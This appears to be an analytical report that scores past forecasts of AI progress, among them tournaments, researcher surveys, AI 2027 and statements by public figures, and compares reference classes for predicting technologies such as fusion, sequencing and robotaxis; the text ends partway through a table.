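In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had professional forecasters predict how well AI models would do on two tests, one of which was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7 percent of them by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model solved 50.3 percent. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much closer. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range, slightly below his median,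 and the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell at the 66th.

### A tournament of 169 forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, also tested forecasters on AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest about threats to humanity that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, and 80 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments on shorter-range questions. They debated in teams, wrote down their reasons and could revise their answers. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

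The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the results AI systems later achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The log scores are original to this report.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
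| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |
| **Log score (higher is better)** | **−2.60** | **−1.55** |

Both groups scored worse than the −0.69 they would have scored by giving every outcome a 50 percent chance. But rapid progress in language models explains most of each of the four results, so they are closer to one independent test than to four.

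The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected that by 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity would become much cheaper and machines would be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air.

| In 2024 | Superforecasters | Climate experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from air, million tons | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

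In both tables the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them less wrong about climate technology and more wrong about AI. A general habit of expecting little change could produce this pattern without any insight into either technology. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate.

A comparison with two simple algorithms supports that suspicion. Individual forecasters beat neither the one that assumed nothing would change nor the one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. Participants still far outperformed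 a sample of educated members of the public.

The organizers hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. They compared forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100, and found correlations close to zero.

The participants also lacked settled views about advanced AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median date for a system that could pass four demanding tests, including a two-hour Turing test, was 2060, while the AI experts' was 2046. Discussion cut the spread of the superforecasters' answers by 38 percent, but the experts' spread grew by 35 percent. In a survey after the tournament, about 26 percent of superforecasters gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive within 50 years,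 which is nearly the same date.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already disagreed in public about the Olympiad. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, whereas Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely. In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky's estimate was "at least 16 percent."

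In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. AI Forecast Ledger records this as a forecast by Yudkowsky that came true. That is too generous, because he gave it a probability of at least 16 percent, which isn't the same as predicting that it would happen. He still beat Christiano by at least 0.69 on the log score, because he gave the outcome at least twice the probability. Christiano was hardly a skeptic by the standards of the time, since his figure was about the same as the tournament experts' 8.6 percent and more than three times the superforecasters' 2.3 percent. One surprising result is also weak evidence about whether AI improves in jumps.

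### Asking the researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round reached 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the first three rounds. Grace and her colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question was when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

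| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | Wait | 50% chance for all occupations | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

The expected date for all tasks moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years in the one year during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers were apparently reacting to progress that everyone could see, which limits how much readers can learn from their dates beyond what is already in the news.

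The two questions describe almost the same achievement, since an occupation is made of tasks, yet the answers differ by about 70 years. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Respondents may have had particular jobs in mind when answering the second question, because it came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and others. In 2023, as usual, people who named a year gave a shorter wait for all tasks (17 years) than those who gave probabilities for fixed years (34 years).

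For 15 of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers in 2023 expected later dates than researchers had in 2016. This suggests that the 2016 forecasts were too hopeful about some of them, but it isn't conclusive, because the old tasks stayed on the list even if AI could arguably do them already.

### The open problem that was thirty years away

One milestone on the list was solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In the December 2024 round, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion, although formal validation could take several years.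 By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

If the solution holds, the arrival ratio is below 0.1 (less than two years instead of 30). A median alone doesn't show how surprised a forecaster should be, but a forecaster with a median wait of 30 years who assumed the same chance every year would have given success by September 2026 a probability of about 4 percent.

Another group had come closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from companies, universities and policy organizations who answer new questions every month. Their median probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 was 60 percent. For 2030 it was 20 percent, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at about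 81 percent or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30 percent or lower, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Panelists with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or year and a half. Those with low estimates tended to ignore the remark or dismiss it as corporate talk. In doing so they discarded the best available evidence about timing, although OpenAI, not DeepMind, published the solution. Distrust of company announcements is still a sensible default, and it would have helped a forecaster with robotaxis.

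### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Short-range forecasters did better, but not uniformly. The table combines two sources. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the median answers from an online survey of 421 people around the start of 2025. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared his own forecasts and those of other panelists with events up to October 2026.

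| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Survey | 40%, end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | Survey | 1.1, end of 2025 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Survey | 88%, end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Survey | 60%, end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | Survey | 62%, end of 2025 | 82% |
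| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Survey | $16 billion, end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32%, end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd | 23%, end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most of LEAP | 3 hours, end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion, end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

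An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The two FrontierMath rows are the most revealing. At the start of 2025, the survey's respondents expected a score of 40 percent within a year and were almost exactly right. Eight months later, Todd expected a lower score at a later date, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The survey's respondents were mostly junior AI professionals recruited through a newsletter and social media, and their outlook was unusual, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their enthusiasm doesn't fully explain their success, because those who expected such machines after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them sooner.

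Todd blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he had assumed a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as a small step, though on a curve of steady improvement it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

He concludes that almost everybody underestimated AI, superforecasters and the public most of all and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He is right that forecasts were generally too low, but he scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when some could already have been exceeded but it was too early to call any of them too high. The forecast he thought most likely to be too optimistic, his own median of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026, still had more than two months to run. Epoch AI waited until 2025 was over and got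 a more mixed result, finding that forecasters had overestimated one benchmark, estimated two well and underestimated two.

In both sources, forecasters underestimated AI revenue. The survey's respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group, yet their forecasts were still too low by nearly half. Many had assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but actual growth was closer to fivefold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised their forecasts only to about $19 billion.

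Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel both raised their estimates of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. For each measure, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means everything would take twice as long.

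Overall they put the pace at about 65 percent, and in July 2026 they raised it to about 75 percent as more data came in. These figures correspond to arrival ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3. According to Todd, the scenario's authors have more recently put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

Accuracy varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-Bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had assumed, partly because they had overestimated the effect at the start.

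This score also depends on grading choices. The 65 percent gives each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider a worse method, gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Progress on their most important indicator, the time horizon for coding tasks, was either on schedule or a third slower than predicted, because an error in their original graph meant it didn't show what their model predicted. They disclosed all of this and chose the less flattering average, which makes their self-assessment more credible than Kurzweil's. They judged most of their descriptive predictions, such as useful but unreliable coding agents, to be on pace, though these are much easier to grade generously.

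Many readers considered the scenario wild, so being late by a third to a half is a good result so far. But this result covers only the first and easiest part of the scenario, since the dramatic events come in 2027.

### Promises with short deadlines

Individual enthusiasts did worse than the groups when they predicted when a major change would happen. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2020 some programs had matched or beaten radiologists at particular tasks such as reading mammograms, so his claim about capability is debatable. But his advice was bad. The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, yet there was still a shortage in 2025, and following his advice would have made it worse.

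In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, but he hadn't limited the forecast to them, and AI Forecast Ledger scores it as a miss. It does the same for Elon Musk's 2024 forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The ledger lists this as a miss too, because few companies outside software could have pointed to a material change. Strictly, though, a prediction with "may" in it can't turn out false, and coding agents did become a real business in 2025. By September, Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

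Todd's rule for such statements is that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it can be expected in six to 18 months. That means an arrival ratio between 1 and 3, a much smaller error than Musk's on self-driving cars or Simon's on chess.

### Marcus and Zitron

Some prominent skeptics underestimated progress. In mid-2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict anything like the advances in mathematics that followed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy." That January, Marcus had correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive in 2025. The prediction was worth making because Musk had publicly forecast the opposite.

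Ed Zitron, who runs a public-relations firm and writes an angry newsletter about the technology industry, has a worse record. Luu, who also audited futurists, reviewed Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Zitron was the AI skeptic Luu had seen people cite most. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts it linked to, and dropped the unfalsifiable claims. Almost all the remaining predictions were wrong.

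- In 2024 Zitron argued that AI models made as few errors as they ever would, which capped their abilities at roughly that year's level.
- He called Google's goal of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired." Gemini had 750 million.
- He saw no realistic buyer for Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. It sold for $60 billion.
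- In November 2024 he described Meta as a dying company. Its revenue grew by 22 percent that year and by 22 percent again the next.

His extreme confidence makes the errors worse. Luu also noticed that Zitron made fewer dated predictions after several had failed.

Zitron claimed that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money, and it raised the money. His critics often misreport this as a forecast that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Luu fairly left the claim out of the score because it was nearly certain to be true. Luu admits that the audit has weaknesses. Luu did it alone and quickly, on four hours' sleep, expects it to contain mistakes, and has already corrected an entry about which model Zitron meant. As the most cited skeptic, Zitron is also likely to be among the most extreme, just as the most publicized promises are likely to be. The audit is strong evidence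 against Zitron's claims about what AI could do, but it can't settle whether AI companies are worth what investors have paid, and Luu allows that some of them may fail.

### Slow change in the economy

Skeptics who expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy by now have been right. But Todd, who thought human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Most forecasters agreed with him, and as of October 2026 he finds no large effect on GDP or employment. Because enthusiasts and skeptics expected the same thing, the outcome is little help in deciding which of them to believe, though it does count against anyone who took Altman's remark as a plan for 2025.

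People have often overestimated the effects of AI while underestimating its abilities. In an earlier forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus, participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's respondents predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 percent did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but become useful as slowly as pessimists predict.

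Revenue is the main exception, and use at work is a smaller one. Most LEAP forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4 percent of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Both are signs that adoption may be speeding up, but they are still small relative to the whole economy, where nearly all work is done without AI.

In the table, a forecast of AI's score on a given date counts as too late if AI passed that score well before then. A probability below 50 percent counts as a forecast that the event would not happen.

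| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning outperforms radiologists within 5 years | At some tasks by 2020 (capability) | None | Disputed |
| Hinton | 2016 | No need to train more radiologists | Still a shortage in 2025 (deployment) | Above 1.8 | Wrong, too early |
| Steinhardt's forecasters | 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% (capability) | Below 1 | Wrong, too late |
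| Christiano | 2022 | 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in 2025 (capability) | None | Wrong, too late |
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | At least 16% chance of the same | Gold in 2025 (capability) | None | Disputed |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of the same | Gold in 2025 (capability) | None | Wrong, too late |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in 2025 (capability) | None | Wrong, too late |
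| Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Not by then (capability) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
| Zitron | 2024 | AI abilities capped near 2024 levels | Large gains by 2026 (capability) | 0 | Wrong, too late |
| Surveyed AI researchers | 2024 | Famous open mathematics problem solved in about 2054 | 2026, if the solution holds (capability) | Below 0.1 | Wrong, too late |
| Marcus | 2025 | No human-level AI in 2025 | None by then (capability) | Above 1 | Right |
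| Altman | 2025 | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Mainly in software (deployment) | None | Disputed |
| Amodei | 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in 3 to 6 months | Only at some companies in 2025 (deployment) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
| Todd | 2025 | Most of the economy much as normal for a while | No large effect by October 2026 (deployment) | None | Right |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% (capability) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
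| *AI 2027* | 2025 | OpenAI earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion (deployment) | About 1.0 | Right |
| Marcus | About 2025 | Schmidt's forecast for AI in mathematics is fantasy | Hundreds of open problems solved by October 2026 (capability) | None | Wrong, too late |
| Todd | 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 (capability) | Below 0.3 | Wrong, too late |
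| Most of the LEAP panel | About 2025 | Time horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026 | April 2026 (capability) | Below 1 | Wrong, too late |

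## Which reference classes would have predicted the reversals

A forecaster who takes the outside view has to choose which past cases to compare a new one with, and every case resembles many others. In 2016 a robotaxi was a product that carmakers had promised by a certain date, a piece of software, a vehicle that needed a permit, and the goal of almost thirty years of research. Each description puts it in a different reference class, with a different expected wait.

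Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek points out that the probability of an event can change with how people classify it. Many philosophers treat this as a flaw in frequentism, which equates probability with how often something happens within a class. Hájek argues that rival theories have versions of the same problem, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so a forecaster can't avoid it by calling an estimate a personal opinion.

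The choice of reference class can change an estimate a great deal. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimated the chance that by 2036 AI would be able to do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson considered four reference classes, including the goals of serious research fields and well-known mathematical conjectures. They gave chances of success in the first year of research ranging from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50. In the simplest version of the calculation, those two figures led to chances of 0.5 percent and 12 percent by 2036.

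People in a dispute tend to pick the reference class that supports their view. Fusion skeptics cite seventy years of missed dates, and enthusiasts cite the rapid rise in tokamak performance up to 1995. AI skeptics cite Simon and Newell's 1957 forecasts, and enthusiasts cite benchmark scores. The National Research Council committee that reviewed Drexler's work was unusual in naming both a hopeful comparison (early rocketry) and a discouraging one (space elevators).

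### Six questions with known answers

A fair test needs a rule for deciding which technologies belong to each class, and someone must have been able to apply that rule at the time. It also needs a question with a clear answer in each field. In the table, that question is whether each goal was reached by a date that hopeful forecasters were discussing.

| Case | Year of forecast | Goal and date | Did it arrive? |
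|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | 1990 | Human sequence by 2005 | Yes, in 2003 |
| Protein structures | 2018 | About 85 on CASP's hard targets by 2022 | Yes, in 2020 |
| Grid fusion | 1976 | Demonstration reactor by 1998 | No |
| Assemblers | 1994 | Working assembler by 2014 | No |
| City robotaxis | 2016 | Public driverless taxis in a major US city by 2021 | No |
| AI benchmarks | 2022 | Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yes, in 2025 |

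ERDA's forecast of a fusion reactor depended on funding that never came, so its verdict was "untested." But the reactor still didn't arrive, and a reference class should reflect the chance of losing funding. The answer for robotaxis would be yes if Waymo's 2020 service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, counted as a service in a major city.

The rules, predictions and verdicts below are original to this report. If a class gives a probability below 50 percent, its answer is no.

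### Promoters' dates

This class covers cases in which someone building, selling or campaigning for the technology has publicly given a date. The field tables suggest that such dates are usually too early. In fusion, organizations made nine forecasts that have now been scored right or wrong, and all were wrong. In self-driving cars, companies and their executives got eight of nine wrong. Genomics promoters did better, getting four of eight right.

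The class therefore implies that a goal won't be met by the promised date. That was correct for fusion, assemblers and robotaxis, but wrong for the Human Genome Project, whose planners were as committed to their technology as any fusion company. The class doesn't cover protein structures or the Olympiad, because no developer had promised either result by a particular date.

The main weakness of this class is that "not by the promised date" covers very different outcomes. Robotaxis opened to everyone in San Francisco three years after Ford's date, an arrival ratio of 1.6, but nobody has built a molecular assembler. Someone using this class in 2016 would have been right to doubt Ford's date but couldn't have told from it whether to expect robotaxis in 2024 or 2060.

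### Large one-off projects

A project belongs in this reference class if its managers set a budget and a schedule for one purpose-built undertaking before starting. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the estimated and actual costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. They measured each overrun against the estimate at the final decision to build and adjusted for inflation.

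| Project type | Average cost overrun | Projects over budget by more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Pipelines | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

A full sample like this gives a better base rate than a list of the worst cases. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) has a table of projects with very large cost overruns, such as Boston's Big Dig road tunnel at 220 percent. A forecaster who relied on that table would overestimate the typical overrun.

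These figures concern cost, but projects that run far over budget often run late too. The class therefore implies that both fusion and the Human Genome Project would run late. This is correct for fusion but wrong for the Human Genome Project, which finished early and under budget. The other four cases fall outside the class because none was a single project with a budget.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argue that projects go well when builders repeat one small standard unit, such as a solar cell, and badly when almost every part is made to order. In their data, projects built from standard units ran 12 percent over budget on average, compared with 54 percent for the rest. This explanation would separate genome sequencing, which repeats the same small operation millions of times, from a tokamak, which is nearly all custom work.

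The larger average is an unreliable basis for a forecast. They fitted a curve to the projects that went over budget, in which the share of projects with a cost ratio above *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). For the custom projects, *α* was 0.97, so each doubling of the cost ratio roughly halves the share of projects above it. When *α* is 1 or below, the curve has no finite average, and a few enormous overruns keep moving the average of any real sample. For the standardized projects, *α* was 2.63, so each doubling reduces the share by about five-sixths.

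Another problem is that they chose the groups after seeing the results. They ranked the 23 types by average overrun, noticed that the best ones looked modular, and then classified the top four as modular. That group includes pipelines, with an average overrun of 14 percent, but not roads, at 15 percent. They give engineering reasons for each choice and say that nobody has a reliable measure of modularity, but anyone who draws the line after seeing the ranking will find a difference between the groups. They ask other researchers to repeat the test on new data.

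### Measured trends

Some technologies have improved so steadily that forecasters can extend the line. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several formulas on 62 technologies. For each one they took the data up to some past year, fitted a formula, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. These were two of the best:

Moore's law: cost = *B* × e^(−*mt*)

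Wright's law: cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time, *x* is the number of units made so far, and the other letters are constants fitted to each technology (*B* differs between the two formulas). Wright's law forecast slightly better, but the two were close because production usually grows exponentially. If *x* grows as e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. Switching formulas therefore gives little protection against overly optimistic forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

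Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts go astray. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. Because the shocks add up, the expected squared error *τ* years ahead, from a trend measured over *m* years, grows roughly in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

When forecasts are based on five years of changes, their squared error is more than three times as large twenty years ahead as ten years ahead. Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead also tended to overestimate progress slightly.

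Both studies left out some cases a skeptic would care about. Nagy and his colleagues required at least ten years of cost and production figures, which excluded technologies that nobody had sold. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They judged improvement from each technology's whole history, which a forecaster partway through that history would not have known.

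Fusion and assemblers don't meet the requirement for production data, and neither did robotaxis in 2016. People argue about these technologies the most, so a useful rule has to be looser. It could include any case where someone has measured progress toward the goal in the same units for at least six years. Farmer and Lafond used records of that length for most of their tests.

Fusion qualified in 1976, when the triple product had been rising for seven years. The trend pointed to breakeven around 1984, which left 14 years to build a demonstration reactor. The forecast was therefore that one would be built in time, which was badly wrong. A forecaster who kept checking would have seen the problem by 1984, when the record was about an eighth of the breakeven level. The slower rate of progress since 1978 put breakeven in about 1992. That was a reasonable forecast, since JET came within a factor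 of two of breakeven in 1991, but progress stopped a few years later.

The trend partly reflected rising spending, because physicists had raised the triple product largely by building bigger machines. A forecaster in 1985 could have seen this by asking what the next few points on the graph would cost, but would have missed it by only extending the line.

For protein structures, the trend was too pessimistic. At the earlier average gain, the best score on hard targets would have reached only 78 by 2022, so the answer was no, which was narrowly wrong. Using only the latest gain would have changed the answer to yes. But Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories gave better forecasts, and a longer history here would have included CASP's flat decade and made the predicted date even later.

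The trend also put the $1,000 genome at least 12 years too late. Extending the fall in NHGRI's costs from 2001 to 2006 gives a date of about 2031. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing improved faster than any other technology and was also the most erratic. Its cost fell by 57 percent in an average year, but the range within one standard deviation covers falls of 1 to 81 percent. Technologies that improved faster generally had larger swings.

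The trend class does not cover the other four questions. Nobody had a suitable series for sequencing in 1990, for assemblers or for robotaxis. The MATH test was only about a year old in 2022, and AI systems master many such tests before they have a six-year history. (Shrinking transistors offered a long series to enthusiasts for assemblers, but smaller circuits do not bring anyone closer to a machine that builds things.)

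The trend class does better on quantities that change slowly over short periods, like many of those in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The six cases are harder to predict because people remember them for turning out differently than expected.

### Public benchmarks

A problem belongs to this class if outsiders set the same test for everyone, at least two rounds of results are public, and the best score rose sharply in the latest round. The class implies that someone will reach the goal within a few years.

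In protein folding, CASP met the rule in 2018. In AI, school competition mathematics met it in mid-2022, when the best score on MATH had just reached 50.3 percent. The class predicted yes in both cases and was right both times. The other four fields had no such test. This is the only reference class that correctly predicted a surprise, though going from half of MATH to an Olympiad gold medal was a bigger step than the rule implies.

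A slightly looser rule would fail. Fusion laboratories also publish comparable results, and if the triple product counted as a benchmark, the class would have implied a yes in 1976. The American military's desert races for driverless vehicles met even the strict rule in 2005, when five vehicles finished after none had come close the year before. City robotaxis were still well over a decade away, and this case would count against the rule if the races had not ended by 2016.

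Nobody seems to have collected a large set of past benchmarks, so the class has no proper base rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in either the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018 or the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012. These two examples give some reason to think benchmark scores usually improve without huge jumps.

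### Goals of serious research programs

Davidson's most relevant class consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years to complete. The list leaves out fields that failed, and Davidson tried to correct for this by giving two estimates. The optimistic one is a 50 percent chance of success within 50 years, and the conservative one is 25 percent within 100 years.

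The formula behind them starts with a chance of 1/*N* in the first year and lowers it to 1/(*N* + *k*) after *k* years of failure. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the probability of success in the next *n* years:

*n* ÷ (*N* + *k* + *n* − 1)

The optimistic estimate uses *N* = 50 and the conservative one *N* = 300. The table applies both estimates to the six questions, using a plausible starting year for each field.

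| Case | Field begins | Years allowed | Optimistic | Conservative | Arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | 1990 | 15 | 23% | 5% | Yes |
| Protein structures | 1972 | 4 | 4% | 1% | Yes |
| Grid fusion | 1955 | 22 | 24% | 6% | No |
| Assemblers | 1986 | 20 | 26% | 6% | No |
| City robotaxis | 1987 | 5 | 6% | 2% | No |
| AI benchmarks | 1956 | 3 | 3% | 1% | Yes |

This reference class predicts "no" every time, so it is right about all three non-events and wrong about all three surprises. Its average log score is −1.50 with the optimistic estimate and −2.08 with the conservative one, both much worse than the −0.69 from assigning 50 percent to every event. The optimistic estimate for the Olympiad is close to the superforecasters' 2.3 percent.

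Davidson designed the method for AGI and considered the evidence from every class fairly weak, so this test is harsher than the method was meant for. The method fails because it considers only the passage of time. Under the optimistic estimate, protein structures had a lower chance in 2018 than assemblers had in 1994, mainly because the deadline was closer. Davidson also tried replacing years with growth in the computing power used for AI, which raised the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from about 4 percent to 15 percent. A similar change would probably have helped with proteins and the Olympiad, but forecasters would have needed to know which input mattered.

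### Sudden jumps

When a trend looks poor, enthusiasts sometimes respond that breakthroughs are unpredictable. AI Impacts measured how often breakthroughs happen. For each new record in a technology, it calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the record represented. The first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, for example, put message speed more than 2,000 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts classed a jump as large if it represented at least a century of progress, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to be obvious.

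Of 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this rate as roughly an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies in a separate sample. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the sample's compiler supposed, the rate would be 8 percent.

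Even the higher rate gives little reason to wait for a jump. The trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which means a 2 percent chance in twenty years. Jumps were also rarer in the measures people care about most. They appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in only 2 of the 6 that tracked how well a product did its job, and neither of those had a large one. The count also depends on the growth curve used to predict the trend. The tonnage of British warships jumped eleven times relative to steady exponential growth, but never relative to a curve with a rising growth rate.

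A forecaster who relied only on this class would therefore have answered no to all six questions, getting the same three right and the same three wrong as with research programs. But the forecaster would have been right to expect no large jumps. AlphaFold 2's gain of 29 points in 2020 equaled just under six years of progress at the earlier rate, so it arrived about four years early. Sequencing costs in 2009 were about ten years ahead of the 2001 to 2006 trend, but that lead had built up over three years. Both advances shocked specialists, though neither came close to a century's worth of progress.

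AI Impacts looked only for jumps forward. Fusion's stall after 1995 broke from its trend just as sharply, so a forecaster would also need to know how often progress stops.

### Hits and misses

A dash means that the class does not cover the case.

| Class | Sequencing | Proteins | Fusion | Assemblers | Robotaxis | AI benchmarks | Right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
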